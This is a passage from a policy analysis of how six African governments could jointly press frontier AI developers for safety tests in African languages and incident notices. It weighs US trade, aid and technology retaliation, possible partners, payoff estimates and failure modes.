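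The United States has already used AGOA against a joint African policy. In 2016 East African governments planned to phase out imports of used clothing to help their own manufacturers. An American trade association complained, and Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda backed down to protect their AGOA access. Rwanda kept its higher tariffs. In July 2018 it lost duty-free treatment for its clothing exports, which were worth only about $1.5 million a year.

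South Africa has much more to lose. African countries exported $8.23 billion of goods under AGOA in 2024, about half of it from South Africa, according to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. If Washington responded to a demand by adding a tariff of 10 percentage points on that half, it would come to about $410 million a year, more than eight times the $48 million that a developer might earn in South Africa on the highest estimate given earlier.

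China now gives 53 African countries duty-free access, according to allAfrica's *The U.S. Bought Time on AGOA. Now it Needs a Strategy* (2026). This gives farmers and miners a useful outside option. It helps Lesotho's clothing factories and South Africa's carmakers less, because China makes plenty of clothes and cars itself.

#### Aid and visas

In February 2025 Trump ordered a halt to American aid to South Africa, citing its land law and its genocide case against Israel. Zimbabwe lost American health programmes in 2026 after it rejected the data terms attached to them. A government that depends on American medicine has to assume that a dispute over AI could lead to similar cuts, even though neither of these disputes concerned AI.

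Visa restrictions work faster because they need no investigation. In April 2025 the United States revoked all visas held by South Sudanese citizens after their government refused to admit a deported man it said was Congolese. South Sudan admitted him within days. That December the United States imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's digital rules. African officials will need American visas for the Global Dialogue in New York in 2027, so delegations should include some people already based there.

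#### Chips, models and cloud services

In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including every African country. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A new limit would hurt countries that are building AI data centres, such as South Africa, more than those that rent computing from abroad.

Washington can also cut off access to the models themselves, as it did with Anthropic's most capable ones in June 2026. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that many countries do not trust American assurances of access and have more faith in being able to withhold something in return.

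Ordinary cloud services can stop without any American order. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services after about a week. A ministry could lose a great deal in a week without email or records. Before making any demand, it should store copies of essential data elsewhere and have an open-weight model ready for its most important services.

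### Partners outside Africa

Partners would add customers and make retaliation more expensive for Washington, but each would bring its own disputes.

India probably comes closest to sharing African states' interest in language tests, because developers neglect many of its languages too. Its many ChatGPT users would also get a developer's attention. But India wants a trade deal with the United States. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a deal would lower a proposed American tariff on Indian goods from 25% to 17%. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how India, Singapore and South Korea avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing by delaying commitments, aligning with each side on selected issues, and trying to mediate between their rules. India is therefore more likely to help design a test than to threaten an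 American company.

India and South Africa have made a joint demand before. In October 2020 they asked the WTO to suspend intellectual property rules for COVID-19 vaccines, drugs and tests. The EU was among the opponents. In June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce, members agreed to a much narrower decision that covered only vaccine patents.

Brazil helped win the 2001 declaration on medicines, and working with African states would give it allies in its dispute over digital rules. It might equally decide to avoid further conflict with Washington. In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, called for AI governance centred on the UN, but its statement placed no duties on developers.

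The EU can offer legal powers and test evidence that no African state has. In return, it would get more support for its approach and information about failures that its own tests miss. But it wants other countries to follow its rules, and it has its own companies to protect. When the US trade office threatened fees or restrictions on European services, it named the French developer Mistral AI among the firms that had benefited from access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

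The EU's record with African states includes one large success. At the 2011 climate talks in Durban, it allied with small islands and the least developed countries, most of which are African, and together they got the United States, China and India to agree to negotiate a deal covering every country. That deal became the Paris Agreement. The alliance is the best precedent for drawing the United States and China into new commitments on AI. However, each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, and the United States has left it twice.

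For a first attempt, a small partner may be more useful than any of these three. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that countries gain influence through small groups whose members have complementary strengths. Liu also warns against coercion. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. Singapore would fit this model of small groups well. In 2025 it led members of the testing network in evaluating two models in ten languages, including Swahili.

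### A scenario: language tests and incident notices

Suppose six governments make a joint request to every frontier developer in 2027: Kenya, Tanzania, Nigeria, Ghana, Ethiopia and South Africa. They ask for two things:

- The developer tests each new public model for safety in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Zulu, and publishes the results.
- It tells the six governments about a serious incident when it tells any other government, and within 72 hours if the incident affects their citizens.

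The second request is close to what developers already do. A 2025 California law requires them to report most critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report. In many cases they would only have to send another copy of the report, though sometimes sooner than those rules require.

#### Members and venue

Kenya should lead because it has a seat in the testing network and a draft AI law. Nigeria has the most people and a regulator that has acted against Meta. South Africa has a G20 seat and the largest data centre market, but also the most exports at risk. Ethiopia has a draft law and no AGOA access to lose. Including Tanzania and Ghana makes it harder for a developer to find Swahili and Hausa speakers outside the group.

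The governments should negotiate directly with developers, in Nairobi, and use the network's testing methods, because the UN's Global Dialogue cannot bind a company. Another possible venue is the AI for Good Global Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union launched in July 2026. Rwanda's president co-chairs it, and the digital ministers of Nigeria, Togo and Namibia are members. But it is advisory, and Munga points out that its predecessor made more than 70 recommendations and still missed several of its targets. The commission could endorse an agreement once one exists.

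#### Levers

The group would use a shared tender clause, new speech recordings and secret safety tests. It would leave out minerals, because including them would bring in buyers and ministries with other priorities. It would also leave out fines and digital taxes at first, because these attract American trade investigations.

The clause should apply to Chinese developers on the same terms, which would answer Trump's complaint about a free pass for China. Stanford's Program warns that Washington might use separate deals to break up any alliance that tried to build an alternative to American technology, so the group should also present itself as customers.

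Suppose each government's contracts earn a developer $1.5 million a year in profit. The tests would cost it $3 million a year and the notices $500,000. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the governments would end its contracts if it refused.

| Governments holding together | Profit at stake | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice at a cost of $3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | $9 million | $5.4 million | Accept |
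| Five | $7.5 million | $4.5 million | Accept |
| Four | $6 million | $3.6 million | Accept, barely |
| Three | $4.5 million | $2.7 million | Refuse |

The group can lose two members and still have enough leverage to get a developer to agree. The recordings add slightly to that margin, because 2,000 hours of Hausa speech would reduce a developer's first-year cost of accepting the group's terms to roughly $3 million.

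#### Order of steps

1. By March 2027, each president appoints one negotiator with authority over the relevant ministries. The six promise to tell one another about any offer from a developer. Each also lists the exports, aid and online services it could lose, and arranges backups.
2. By June, Kenyan and Singaporean experts write the secret tests with speakers from each country. They run them on public models as ordinary customers and send the failures privately to the developers.
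3. The governments adopt the tender clause, which takes effect only when four of them have done so.
4. They approach one developer first, preferably one with African partnerships to protect. Anthropic has agreements with Kenya and Rwanda. If it accepts, they offer its competitors the same terms.
5. South Africa and the African Union ask Britain to include both duties in the Manchester Compact, and point to the developer that has already accepted them.
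6. National parliaments add the duties to their AI bills, so that they also cover services sold to banks and private citizens.

The private warning in the second step matters because developers will want to fix an embarrassing failure before anyone publishes it. Legislation comes last because it is the step most likely to provoke Washington, and a law will look less like an attack on American companies if one of them already complies.

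If the developers refuse, the group should fall back on what it can do without them. It can keep testing public models, publish the results, and ask the EU or Britain to share incident reports in confidence. It could also settle for two languages instead of four. This fallback would be worse than having developers test models before release, but the governments would still learn a good deal. They should agree on it before the talks start.

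#### Where it could collapse

| What goes wrong | Early sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A member makes a separate deal | It delays its tender clause, or announces a new research centre with a developer | Continue if four members remain |
| Ministries ignore the clause | The first large tender contains an exemption | Publish every exemption and the minister's reason |
| The developer fixes only a local version | The model fails the same test when a user in London runs it | Require tests of the ordinary public version |
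| The secret questions leak | Scores jump on old questions but not on new ones | Replace the questions |
| Notices arrive too late | Officials first learn of an incident from the press | Get reports through the EU or Britain |
| Washington objects | American officials list the clause as a trade barrier or ask for consultations | Point to equal treatment of Chinese firms, and drop the wording in dispute |

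Exemptions are probably the most likely problem, because they can happen without hostility from anyone. A ministry that needs software before the end of the budget year will be tempted to buy it without the clause. An American objection is less likely but more serious, since Washington could threaten South Africa's exports and offer Kenya better trade terms at the same time. If both countries left, only four governments would remain, and the developer would have almost no reason to agree.

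### If the same group asked for a veto

Suppose the six governments demanded the right to stop any frontier training run they considered dangerous. A developer might think there was a 10% chance each year that one of them would delay a major model, which would cost it $2 billion. The veto would then cost it $200 million a year on average, while the six governments' contracts earn it $9 million.

Adding the rest of Africa would not be enough. On the earlier estimates of revenue and profit margin, a developer earns $48 million to $192 million a year across the whole continent. It would rather lose all of that than accept the veto.

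A developer could not grant the larger demand, a veto over training, on its own, because the US government would treat control over training as a matter of national security. Tariffs that would seem excessive in a dispute over Hausa tests would then seem acceptable to Washington. India and the EU would be unlikely to support a veto they did not share. The group would also have no fallback, since it can test a public model without permission but could not enforce even part of a veto over a training run in Texas. The plan would probably fail when the presidents first decided whether to join, because their governments mostly want more access to frontier models.

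Opening with an extreme demand to make the real one look moderate could backfire here. A developer that had already heard a demand for a veto would suspect that incident notices were the first step towards it.
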